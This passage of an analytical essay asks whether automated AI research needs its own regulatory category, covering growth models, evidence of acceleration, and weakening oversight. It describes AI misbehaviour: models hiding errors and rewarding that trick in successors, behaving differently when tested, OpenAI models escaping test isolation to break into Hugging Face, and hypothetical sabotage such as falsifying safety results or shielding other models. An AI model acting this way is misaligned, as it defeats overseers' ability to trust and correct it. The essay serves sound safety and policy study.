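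The participants were split over red lines, which Field and colleagues defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Even supporters saw practical problems. One researcher at a frontier company thought verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". A participant who had left such a company said that a limit set too early could block useful work and one set too late would be useless. A third called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Almost all participants favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far companies had automated their research, and five clearly preferred these to rigid thresholds.

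These numbers do not reliably show what AI researchers in general believe, because the sample was not random and only 14% of those invited took part. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion" and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. They sought out critics, but people who find the subject important were probably more likely to agree to an interview.

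The counting has weaknesses too. Field identified the themes alone, so we can't tell whether a second reader would have found "meta risk" in the same 18 transcripts. Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts. The interviewers also asked whether automated AI research might be "significantly amplifying other risks", which could have prompted some people to say that it was. The paper gives two different figures for how many participants expected companies to keep research-capable models to themselves. The figure is 17 of 25 in the abstract, but half of the 20 who answered clearly in the results. The interviews are more useful as a record of how informed people reason about the problem.

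### A worked example

A simple example with invented figures shows why someone might regulate a risk factor. Suppose three pathways to catastrophe have yearly probabilities of 1%, 0.5% and 0.5%, and a risk factor triples each probability.

| Situation | A | B | C | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the factor | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | about 2% |
| With the factor | 3% | 1.5% | 1.5% | about 6% |
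| Close pathway A | 0% | 1.5% | 1.5% | about 3% |
| Halve the factor, from 3 to 1.5 | 1.5% | 0.75% | 0.75% | about 3% |
| Do both | 0% | 0.75% | 0.75% | about 1.5% |

Halving the factor reduces the total as much as closing the largest pathway completely. The totals are approximate because two catastrophes could happen in the same year. If the pathways are independent, the exact total with the factor is 5.9%, and either policy brings it to just under 3%.

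The example also shows why Ord's shares need not add up. Removing the factor would cut the total risk by 4 percentage points, from 6% to 2%. Closing pathway A alone would cut it by 3 points, and closing B or C alone would cut it by 1.5. These cuts add up to 10 points, more than the total of 6, because removing the factor would eliminate some of the same risk as closing the pathways.

The tie between the two policies depends on the factor affecting every pathway equally. If it tripled only A, the total would be 4%. Closing A would then reduce the total to 1%, while halving the factor would reduce it only to 2.5%. Unknown pathways make halving the factor more effective by comparison. If there were a fourth pathway that nobody had noticed, also with a probability of 0.5% before the factor tripled it, closing A would leave a total of 4.5%. Halving the factor would leave 3.75%, because it would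 also reduce the risk from the unnoticed pathway.

The example also assumes that the two policies are equally feasible and cost the same, and that the factor does only harm. Automated AI research might triple the risk from B and C but reduce the risk from A, perhaps by speeding up safety research. Slowing it would then remove some protection against A. Yearly probabilities can also be misleading. If the factor only brings a dangerous model forward by three years, it raises the risk during those years but may not raise the total over several decades, unless defences would have improved in the meantime.

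The multiplier for automated AI research is unknown. Ord warned 80,000 Hours that arguments about one danger worsening another often overstate the effect. He gave the example of a one in 20 chance of climate change so extreme that it multiplies some other risk by ten. If the other risk is extinction from a natural pandemic, which he puts at about one in 10,000 per century, the extra risk is less than one in 20,000. A factor matters most when it is likely to occur and the risks it multiplies are already large. Automated AI research is already under way, so it needs no discount for being unlikely. But an intelligence explosion may never happen, and any estimate of the multiplier should allow for that.

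### Drink-driving and the choice of target

Drink-driving is a risk factor too. Most drunk drivers get home without hurting anyone, and when people die, the crash is the direct cause. Most countries nevertheless set a limit on blood alcohol and punish drivers who exceed it, even if they haven't hit anything. Few people would say that the police should ignore drunk drivers and deal only with crashes. These countries also address the harm more directly, with seat belts, crash barriers and penalties for causing a death.

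Alcohol is an unusually easy risk factor to regulate. It makes many kinds of crash more likely, a breath test detects it within minutes, and a driver loses very little by taking a taxi. Tiredness also causes crashes, but the police have no equivalent test. Many countries limit lorry drivers' hours but act against most other tired drivers only if they drive dangerously. Both alcohol and tiredness are risk factors, and the law treats them differently for practical reasons.

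The case for regulating a risk factor is stronger when the factor worsens many harms at once, especially unforeseen ones. Automated AI research probably meets this condition, because improving general-purpose models can make them better at biology, hacking and much else at the same time. Its effects are indirect, but that is no reason to take them less seriously. Liu, Lauta and Maas argue in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* that slower or less direct routes to human extinction are just as deadly as sudden ones and may be more likely.

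The case for a separate category is also stronger if controls on the individual harms are weak or would come too late. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) says that safety frameworks are especially valuable for severe risks with a credible pathway to extreme harm and effects that could be immediate or irreversible. It includes full automation of AI research under autonomous behaviour, partly because this could leave less time to address other risks. That reason describes a risk factor, so the industry has not treated the distinction between hazards and risk factors as a barrier to listing automated research as a danger.

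A regulator would also have fewer parties to watch if it focused on developers, because only a few companies build frontier models, while a great many people might misuse them. Chin invokes the principle that responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, which favours acting early in the chain. But Chin considers such measures insufficient on their own, because many of the risks lie outside developers' control.

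Automated AI research is harder to measure. It has no equivalent of a breath test, and even METR's assessors could only place Anthropic's acceleration within a wide range. A large risk factor is a poor target if regulators cannot tell whether they have reduced it. *A critique of The Precipice*, written by four participants in a "red team" challenge, faults Ord for estimating the size of each risk but hardly trying to estimate how easy it would be to reduce. The four also worried that lobbyists could give a danger's role as a risk factor more or less weight to suit their case.

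Ord called the concept of a risk factor dangerous, because almost anything can affect existential risk and people may use the concept to justify work they already wanted to do. Electricity and mathematics degrees help companies build more capable AI, yet hardly anyone would regulate them as catastrophic risks. A legislator would need to show that automated AI research has a large effect on those risks and that a rule could reduce it.

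Whether a rule is justified also depends on the benefits it would sacrifice. Society loses almost nothing when people stop driving drunk, but faster AI research could bring new medicines and better safety methods. A duty to report on the research would sacrifice few of these benefits, so it could be worthwhile even if the multiplier is modest. Slowing the research could sacrifice many of them, so it would be hard to justify without at least a rough estimate of how much the research multiplies the other risks.

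## The argument that AI progress would outrun government and defence

A regulator might not need to know how much automated AI research multiplies each danger if the research would soon move too fast for anyone to respond. The argument from speed has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will automate most AI research.
2. Automation will make AI capabilities improve much faster.
3. Laws and physical defences cannot speed up by the same amount.
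4. Rules written separately for each danger, such as biological weapons or cyberattack, will therefore arrive too late.
5. So automated AI research needs a category of its own, prepared in advance.

Chan and colleagues argue for most of these steps in their September paper on an intelligence explosion.

### Will AI automate most AI research?

AI research will probably be automated if current trends continue. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research. Chan and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubled about every seven months at first, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continues, by mid-2028 AI will complete tasks that take a person several months. AI research is also unusually easy to automate because it takes place on computers, many of its results come with a score, and the companies trying to automate it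 have detailed records of how their own staff work.

Some insiders expect AI research to become fully automated. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's estimate of a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Lermen cautions that such statements come from commercial companies.

The trend in task length is becoming harder to check. Globaia, a site that charts AI progress, puts the longest tasks at roughly 17 hours of skilled human work in April 2026, but notes that METR considers its own measurements unreliable above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that the research abilities of public models were still rising quickly and getting harder to measure. A forecast of months-long tasks therefore extends the trend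 well beyond the range that anyone can measure properly.

The remaining work, such as choosing what to study, may also be the hardest to hand over to AI. According to Globaia, METR's assessors found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

It is therefore reasonable to expect most AI research to be automated within a few years, but full automation is much less certain. This matters because the best-known calculations of how much progress would speed up assume full automation.

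### Would automation greatly speed up progress?

The case for a large acceleration rests on a feedback loop. AI systems that can do research add to a company's workforce, and the larger workforce produces better algorithms, data and code. These make the next AI systems more capable or reduce the computing power they need, so the same chips can support a better or bigger workforce, and the cycle repeats.

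AI systems could do the work of millions of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In one set of research tests, agents used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would be equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's. But even 2 million would be far more than the thousands of researchers frontier companies employ.

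Twenty million researchers would make less than twenty thousand times as much progress as a thousand, because they would duplicate each other's work and because discoveries get harder once someone has made the easy ones. Economists measure this with the returns to research effort, or r, which is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles once.

After full automation, better software increases research effort, and r determines how the pace of progress changes. If r is below 1, each doubling of software quality takes longer than the one before. If r is exactly 1, each doubling takes the same amount of time. If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last for as long as r stays above 1.

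In the model that Chan and colleagues use, software quality A grows according to

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Under full automation, E rises in proportion to A. Substituting a multiple of A for E makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate increases over time only if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that r, defined as λ/β, is above 1.

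Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three areas of AI research. Their central estimates, as Chan and colleagues report them, range from 1.2 to 1.9. The averages for the three areas are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which matches recent gains in training efficiency, progress will be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take around five weeks.

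The table compares this result with two other values of r. For the top row, β is 1 and λ is an invented 0.8.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Ninth | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 months | 5.2 | 5.9 | 13.6 | about 75 months |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | about 40 months |
| 1.39 | 4.5 months | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.5 | about 17 months |

A modest error in r would change the forecast completely, and the estimates are imprecise. Their 90% credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and the first two include values at which progress would slow down. Ho and Whitfill used the number of people publishing papers as a stand-in for research effort. Computing power also grew rapidly over the same period, and some of the progress they attributed to researchers may have come from larger computers, which would make the estimates of r too high. But most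 estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make those estimates too low.

Other models predict less acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research, which is in effect r, at 1, and at that value the tenfold speed-up disappears. Lermen assumes that an AI researcher's ability improves in proportion to its current level, which also corresponds to r = 1 and produces steady exponential growth. Lermen calls the process self-amplifying but acknowledges that AI progress already looks exponential. On Lermen's figures, effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) doubles every 3.7 months without full automation.

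### What could slow the loop

The model of r leaves out four frictions, and any of them could break the loop even if r is well above 1.

Computing power may be the most serious limit on AI progress, because automating software research does not produce more chips for experiments. Chan and colleagues cite limited data suggesting that software alone cannot drive an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they must. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in a frontier model, but researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small ones and may get better at it.

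Data could also run short, because the supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers get round this by having models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. This method suits AI research, where an agent can test a change and see whether it helped, better than biology, where the feedback often has to come from a laboratory.

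Tasks that resist automation would become bottlenecks as other tasks sped up. Chan and colleagues cite an economic model in which fast enough automation could overcome these bottlenecks, but the model covers hardware as well as software. There are also no good data on which tasks will resist automation.

The last of the four is that a large training run can take months, while the ninth doubling in the calculation above takes about two weeks. To progress that fast, companies would have to improve existing models without retraining them, or make training much more efficient. They already do both to some extent, but it is unclear how far either can go.

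Chan and colleagues conclude that there is a coherent route to an intelligence explosion, which is a fair reading of this evidence. But the second premise of the speed argument is the stronger claim that progress will speed up greatly. At present this is only a serious possibility, and the case for it depends increasingly on whether progress has already begun to accelerate.

### Has progress already sped up?

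In August 2026 the public evidence conflicted on whether AI progress had accelerated. Anthropic's benchmarks suggested that its Mythos models had started a new, higher trend, while Fist and colleagues reported that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index had risen at a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

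Newer data favour acceleration. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the same index. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes this as above what the earlier trend predicted. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so a rise of 14 points a year would have brought the record to about 167 by the time of Fable 5.2's score, which was therefore roughly half a year ahead of the trend. A single model can be an outlier, however, and it will take several more to establish a new trend.

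METR's study of Anthropic found a bigger acceleration. According to Globaia, the company's models gained about 15 points a year on Anthropic's own version of the index before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

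Much of the difference between the two pictures comes from unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos, with no change of pace before or after it. That view is hard to maintain once internal models are included. Outsiders who rely on public benchmarks may therefore notice an acceleration late.

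The METR result is not conclusive. Including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4, and METR offers two explanations. Anthropic may have been behind its rivals in 2025 and partly catching up since, in which case 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or the rivals' older models may have been tuned to these benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low. On METR's independence, the AP reporters Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but that AI companies give it access to models and tokens for its research.

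In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI having dramatically accelerated the company's progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version.

Cotra also explains why keeping progress at twice its previous pace would require more and more help from AI. At first, AI would have to make researchers about four to nine times as fast. Because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, the necessary speed-up would be nearer ten times after several months and would continue to rise. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. If they are right, AI assistance has so far grown quickly enough to outweigh diminishing returns, but it would have to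 go on growing for the new pace to last.

The evidence fits both a one-time jump, after which progress continues at about twice its old rate, and a compounding speed-up, in which each gain speeds up the next. Globaia reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put METR's findings into its own model and projected that 2027 will bring about two years of progress at the old rate if the pace holds, or four or five if the gains compound. METR's report does not establish which is happening. METR saw no clear bottleneck over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

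All these measurements favour tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI likewise warns that the acceleration it found in 2024 may not extend to work that is harder to verify. A computer can check within seconds whether a hack succeeded, but only a laboratory test can show whether a designed virus works. An acceleration confined to easily checked tasks would therefore probably increase the danger from cyberattacks sooner than from biological weapons.

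### Can laws and defences keep pace?

Major laws usually take years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024, with most of its duties due to apply two years later. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the proposal, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models while still negotiating. Technical standards also take years. ISO says its own usually take about three, from first proposal to publication.

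Administrative procedures can be slower still. American agencies must write an environmental impact statement before they take major actions that significantly affect the environment. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites a 2014 government estimate that the average statement took 1,675 days, or more than four and a half years.

But these delays are partly a matter of choice. In 2023, Congress set a two-year limit for environmental impact statements. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, went from introduction to taking effect in about a year. Legislators can move very fast when they agree there is an emergency. Britain's Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act six days after the government introduced it, although COVID-19 had spread widely by then.

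Physical defences are harder to speed up. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine two days later. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, that December. The previous record, for mumps, was about four years. Nearly all of the eleven months in 2020 went on testing and manufacturing, so an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only a couple of days. AI could help with the rest by planning trials or running factories more efficiently, but it can't make a volunteer's immune system respond sooner. After the first authorisation, most of the world's population still waited months or years for a dose.

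An attacker who used a virus would face fewer of these delays. Chan and colleagues note that a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Fist and colleagues add that current models can already design working viral genomes and outperform virologists at troubleshooting complex laboratory protocols. The premise that defence cannot speed up as much as danger is therefore well supported for biology.

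Cyber defence has a better chance because attack and defence both consist mainly of software. The same model can find a flaw for an attacker or for the company that needs to repair it. Fist and colleagues give two examples of defenders getting a head start: Anthropic's Project Glasswing and a US government programme that provides 30 days of early access to new models. Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, links to data indicating that the number of cyber incidents stayed flat after the release of Claude Fable 5, which is some evidence that defenders are coping.

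Even in software, though, a fix protects users only once it reaches them. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model studied patches that had not yet reached users to work out which flaws it could attack. Distribution was the slow step, as it was for vaccines, but automatic updates can shorten it to days.

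Defences against loss of control depend on safety research. AI could speed up this research too, but Lermen doubts that it would do so as much as for research that makes models more capable. Researchers who want a more capable model can score each attempt against a benchmark, but there is no comparable score for whether a model is honest or will accept correction. A model may also notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic's models beat human researchers on one safety problem, but people had already found a way to score the answers, which is often the hard part.

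### Automating compliance

AI could speed up regulation as well as defence. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI systems to take over many of the tasks that rules impose on companies, such as running safety evaluations, compiling transparency reports and reporting incidents to regulators. California estimated the initial cost of complying with its 2018 consumer privacy law at about $55 billion. High costs are one reason legislators hesitate to act early, and they would have less reason to hesitate if automation made compliance cheap.

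O'Keefe and Frazier propose "automatability triggers", under which a regulation takes effect only when AI can do most of the compliance work below a set cost. Legislators could then pass a rule years before the tools exist without burdening small companies in the meantime. The two lawyers generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, which makes the proposal a promising basis for compromise.

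A rule that took effect once AI systems could design, run and write up safety evaluations on their own would solve only part of the timing problem. A legislature would still have to agree on the rule, and a company would still have to pay for substantive changes such as stronger security. Such a system could probably do a good deal of AI research too, so the rule might take effect only when the acceleration was already under way. A regulator would also have to trust AI systems to report honestly on other AI systems, which would be unwise if people could no longer check them.

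### A queue of undefended dangers

If research speeds up and defence does not, the number of dangerous capabilities without a defence grows. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that defenders start work on each new dangerous capability as soon as it appears and take nine months to build a defence. If one appears each year, it is undefended for nine months out of twelve, so an average of 0.75 are undefended at any given time. If four appear each year, the average is 4 × 0.75, or three, even though the defenders work as fast as before.

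| Situation | New capabilities per year | Months undefended | Average number undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow research | 1 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Fast research | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Fast research, but AI cuts three months from each defence | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Fast research, but defenders start six months early | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Research held to half the fast pace | 2 | 9 | 1.5 |

To get back to 0.75 by working faster, defenders would have to finish each defence in two and a quarter months. That might be possible for software but, judging by experience so far, not for a vaccine. Starting early helps more than anything else in the table, but defenders could do it only if they knew which capability was coming.

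The example assumes there are enough people to work on every defence at once. A single team that had to finish each defence before starting the next could complete only four in three years. With four new capabilities a year, eight of the twelve would still be undefended by then, and the backlog would keep growing. On the other hand, the example treats every capability as equally dangerous, and faster research might mostly produce small variations that existing defences already cover.

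### Do rules for each danger arrive too late?

Rules can be in place before defences are ready. A law could set a threshold for biological weapons capability years before any model reaches it, and forbid companies to release a model above that threshold without safeguards. The law would apply to the first such model, however quickly the company built it. Faster research would then leave more models waiting for safeguards, but the public would be no more exposed. So the fourth premise is too strong for dangers that legislators have already identified and can test for.

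The argument is more convincing when a danger is new or when the model is outside the control of a cautious company. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Suppose a company discovers a dangerous capability, withholds the model and warns the government at once. If the defence takes nine months and an open model acquires the same capability after four, everyone is exposed for five months even though the company obeyed every rule. Slower progress at the frontier could give defenders more time, but only if the companies behind it also slowed down.

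### A separate category or faster institutions?

The premises support faster institutions more clearly than a separate risk category. Quicker vaccine trials, automatic software updates and laws with deadlines would help against dangers from any source, including AI progress sped up by new chips or a better training method. Governments could also rely on general emergency powers. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act, for example, defines an emergency by the threat of serious damage to people, the environment or security, and allows ministers to make temporary regulations in response, whatever technology is responsible.

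General emergency powers have two weaknesses in dealing with an acceleration in AI research. A government has to notice the emergency before it can use them, and the first signs would probably be inside a company, in models it had not released. With COVID-19, by contrast, ministers knew about the emergency because people were visibly ill. A power that covers almost any emergency is also easier to abuse than a narrower one. Chan and colleagues warn that even a mechanism designed for AI could let a government slow research at every company except one it favoured.

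A duty to report on the pace and automation of AI research would address the first weakness, and it has to be specific to AI research because no other rule would produce the same information. Chan and colleagues also want governments to prepare responses and activate them as evidence emerges. They suggest, among other things, emergency plans, limits on how much capabilities can increase in a given period, and arrangements with data centres to pause particular research workloads. A legislature could approve such measures now and leave them dormant, which would do little harm if the forecasts turned out to be wrong.

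Whether the law should go further and restrict the research itself depends mostly on which of METR's two possible futures occurs. If the pace of progress has doubled once and stays there, governments and defenders need to become about twice as fast, which is difficult but possible in many areas. If each gain speeds up the next, any fixed improvement in institutions will eventually fall short. Fist and colleagues describe scenarios in which jumps as large as the one at Mythos come every week or even every day. If each weekly jump brought one new danger, the queue would average 39 undefended capabilities. To bring it back to 0.75, defenders would have to finish each defence in about five days, which is too short for any clinical trial. In that case only slower research or much earlier preparation would keep the queue under control, and speed alone would justify a category with the power to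 slow the research.

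## The argument that research without human oversight is dangerous in itself

Even if AI progress never sped up, some researchers would worry about a company whose AI systems wrote the code, ran the experiments and judged the results. Its staff could lose both the chance and the skill to notice faults, and one model might then pass those faults on to the next. Control over the technology would also rest with fewer people.

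Chan and colleagues, in their March paper on measuring automation, define oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for example by checking AI-written code. The "oversight gap" is the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. Automation can widen this gap because agents produce more work to check and people who no longer do the work get worse at checking it.

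### From delegation to an inherited fault

A company that wants its next model to be better at repairing software might ask its current model to write a thousand practice problems, each with a program that scores the answers. Companies already do this kind of thing. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on automated AI research in July 2025. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that one participant, an employee of a frontier company, had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments.

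When a program crashes, the current model sometimes hides the error message without fixing the cause, and nobody has noticed. Some of its scoring programs therefore accept answers that hide errors in the same way.

Staff could catch this by reading the problems, but there are a thousand of them. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also found that the amount of code in leading open-source AI projects had grown while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. This could mean that the code was better, but also that reviewers were skimming.

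Anyone who checks a sample of a model's work will probably read the model's explanation first. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes an analysis by researchers at Oxford and the nonprofit SaferAI, who warn that reviewers tend to accept an agent's account of what its code does. The researchers relied on public descriptions of how companies operate, so they could identify weak points but not measure how often they cause harm.

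The company also has a second copy of the model check the problems. This helps less than it seems to, because the copy has the same weakness. Suppose the model makes 100 serious faults and any reviewer misses 20% of them. If an AI reviewer and a human reviewer miss faults independently, four get past both, but all 20 get through if the company replaces the human with another copy of the AI reviewer that misses the same ones.

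The next model trains on the problems and learns that hiding an error earns a reward. The evaluations meant to reveal this can miss it, because the old model also wrote some of them and left the same gap. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Lermen reports that when Anthropic examined the internal workings of its Mythos Preview model, it found signs of such recognition in 29% of test transcripts, although the model mentioned it in only about 1%.

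The new model scores well, so the company uses it to develop its successor. By then, even if someone finds the fault, removing it is expensive because the company would have to retrain the model.

Some evidence supports several of these steps, but none of these researchers documents the whole chain in a frontier model. The evidence on lost skill is also indirect. Bodkin and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help were worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and debugging than those who learned it without. Researchers who already know how to train a model might lose much less skill, but the people who replace them might never acquire it.

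### Do faults build up or get fixed?

Anthropic says the rare misalignment in today's models (behaviour their developers did not intend) could become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors. It says the models could instead be good enough at research, and well enough aligned, to find solutions that people have missed. Anthropic adds that people may be unable to build tools to tell which is happening.

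How many faults build up depends on how many each generation adds and what share of the inherited ones the company removes. Suppose each generation adds 20 unnoticed faults, and the company finds and removes half of those the model has inherited. The total goes from 20 to 30 to 35 and levels off at 40. In general, it levels off at the number of new faults divided by the share of inherited faults removed, so a company that removed only a tenth would end up with 200. If the inherited faults also made the remaining ones harder to find, the total might never level off.

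Automation could raise the share that companies remove. Chan and colleagues point out that agents leave detailed logs and that a company can watch them continuously, which human employees would not accept. They also compare automation to the move to higher-level programming languages. Programmers could no longer see in detail what the machine was doing, but they could write more complex software that still behaved roughly as they intended. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an agent makes its own choices instead of following fixed rules as a compiler does.

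Anthropic found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website before they reached users. This is some evidence that AI review works, but Anthropic's engineers wrote that code, so it is stronger evidence that AI catches mistakes people miss than that a model would catch its own.

The speed of review also matters. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI was monitoring about 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic, but the review came about 30 minutes later, sometimes after staff had accepted the code. People at Anthropic read about thirty summaries of agent activity a week.

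*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, assesses oversight more generally, drawing on 25 expert interviews and a literature review. It concludes that existing methods largely work on today's models but depend on features that future models may lack, such as the human-readable text in which many models reason. The institute identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, and warns that some of the decline could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track the features that oversight depends on.

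### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking internal cybersecurity tests got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were not doing automated AI research, so the incident does not show that such research produces flawed successor models.

The Hugging Face incident does show that a leading developer can miss a serious problem while people are still in charge. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams saw early signs in late May, but that the leaders who responded to a related security problem in July did not see their significance. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but none was running on these tests. It later calculated that the current version of the monitor would have alerted staff more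 than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had the capacity for better oversight and did not use it, which is a different failure from the loss of skill that critics of automation fear.

One finding is closer to the argument about inherited faults. OpenAI established only in retrospect that an earlier training run, which contributed to the main model involved, had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. A fault can therefore grow unrecognised during training even when people run the process. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring and linked it to automatic alerts. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents.

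### Risks of the process and risks of rapid progress

In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) are more concerned with deliberate sabotage than with accidental faults, which are the milder version of the problem. A model with goals of its own might plant dangerous knowledge or goals in training data, falsify the results of a safety experiment, or fail to report bad behaviour by another model it was supposed to check. It might also use the company's computers for unauthorised research. A rogue employee could also misuse AI agents.

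Clymer and colleagues separate these risks of the automated process from the risks of rapid gains in capability, which include governments failing to notice new dangers in time and stolen or escaped models continuing to improve themselves. The two groups are related, but the risks of the automated process can arise even if progress does not speed up.

Each group has its own threshold that serves as a deadline for safeguards. A company reaches the first when giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. By then, its staff should thoroughly understand how the company trains and tests its models, and should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power. A company reaches the second threshold when AI agents can improve to catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with limited computing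 power and little human help. By then, it should be telling its government promptly about catastrophic risks and should be able to prevent its models from being stolen or escaping. Clymer and colleagues think companies may never reach the second threshold.

Anthropic may already have crossed the first threshold. If AI made its staff four times as productive, as they estimated in March 2026, giving up AI would cut their output by 75%, more than the roughly 50% lost by laying off half of them. But if AI made them only 1.55 times as productive, as Redwood Research estimates, giving it up would cut output by 35%, and Anthropic would still be below the threshold. Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", which is appropriate for a measure this uncertain.

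### Are the risks new in kind?

Lermen wants researchers to treat automated AI research as "a distinct safety problem". The argument is partly about acceleration and partly about the volume of work. If 10,000 agents each produced 1,000 tokens a second, together they would produce nearly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would average roughly 100 million words a day, or about one ten-thousandth of the total. If the number of agents grew as fast as the world's AI computing power, the share those people could read would fall to about a millionth after four years.

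People would therefore have to rely on AI-written summaries and need an AI system they could trust to write them. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, aims partly to build such a system, but Lermen expects that research to lag. Studies of automation outside AI have found that people also tend to check an automated process less once it has worked a few times.

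The calculation exaggerates the problem, because tokens include a model's intermediate reasoning, and nobody reviews everything their human colleagues think. Research directors have always relied on summaries. With automated research, however, there may be work that no human has understood at any stage. When people do the research, at least the person who ran an experiment usually knows what it involved. Ten thousand copies of one model may also all make the same mistakes, whereas human researchers make different ones.

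How far people will be excluded is disputed. Toner and colleagues describe several possible futures. In one, AI takes over more and more of the research until people understand almost none of it. In another, some activities remain hard to automate, progress stays manageable and people remain closely involved. In a third, further progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work, so people remain central even if progress is very fast. Participants at the CSET workshop disagreed widely about how likely the extreme scenarios were, but broadly agreed that they were possible and worth preparing for.

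New evidence may not settle the disagreement, because each side can explain away findings that seem to contradict it. At the time of the workshop, models were bad at operating a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could call this a sign of limited intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software and predict quick improvement. If AI takes over more tasks, the person who expected slow progress can say those tasks were the easy ones. Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether researchers keep finding new tasks that AI cannot do. If they do, that would be some evidence that people will keep a role.

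Experts also disagree about how much people need to understand for AI research to be safe. Some that UK AISI interviewed thought it might be enough to monitor what models do and block suspicious actions, even if people could no longer follow the models' reasoning. That could stop a model that tries to copy itself to another computer, but it would do little about a badly designed scoring program, because it looks like ordinary work.

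### Concentration of power

Automation could also concentrate power, both inside a company and between the company and everyone else.

Executives would need the cooperation of fewer people inside the company, and Chan and colleagues warn that a handful of people could make the decisions about dangerous capabilities with few checks.

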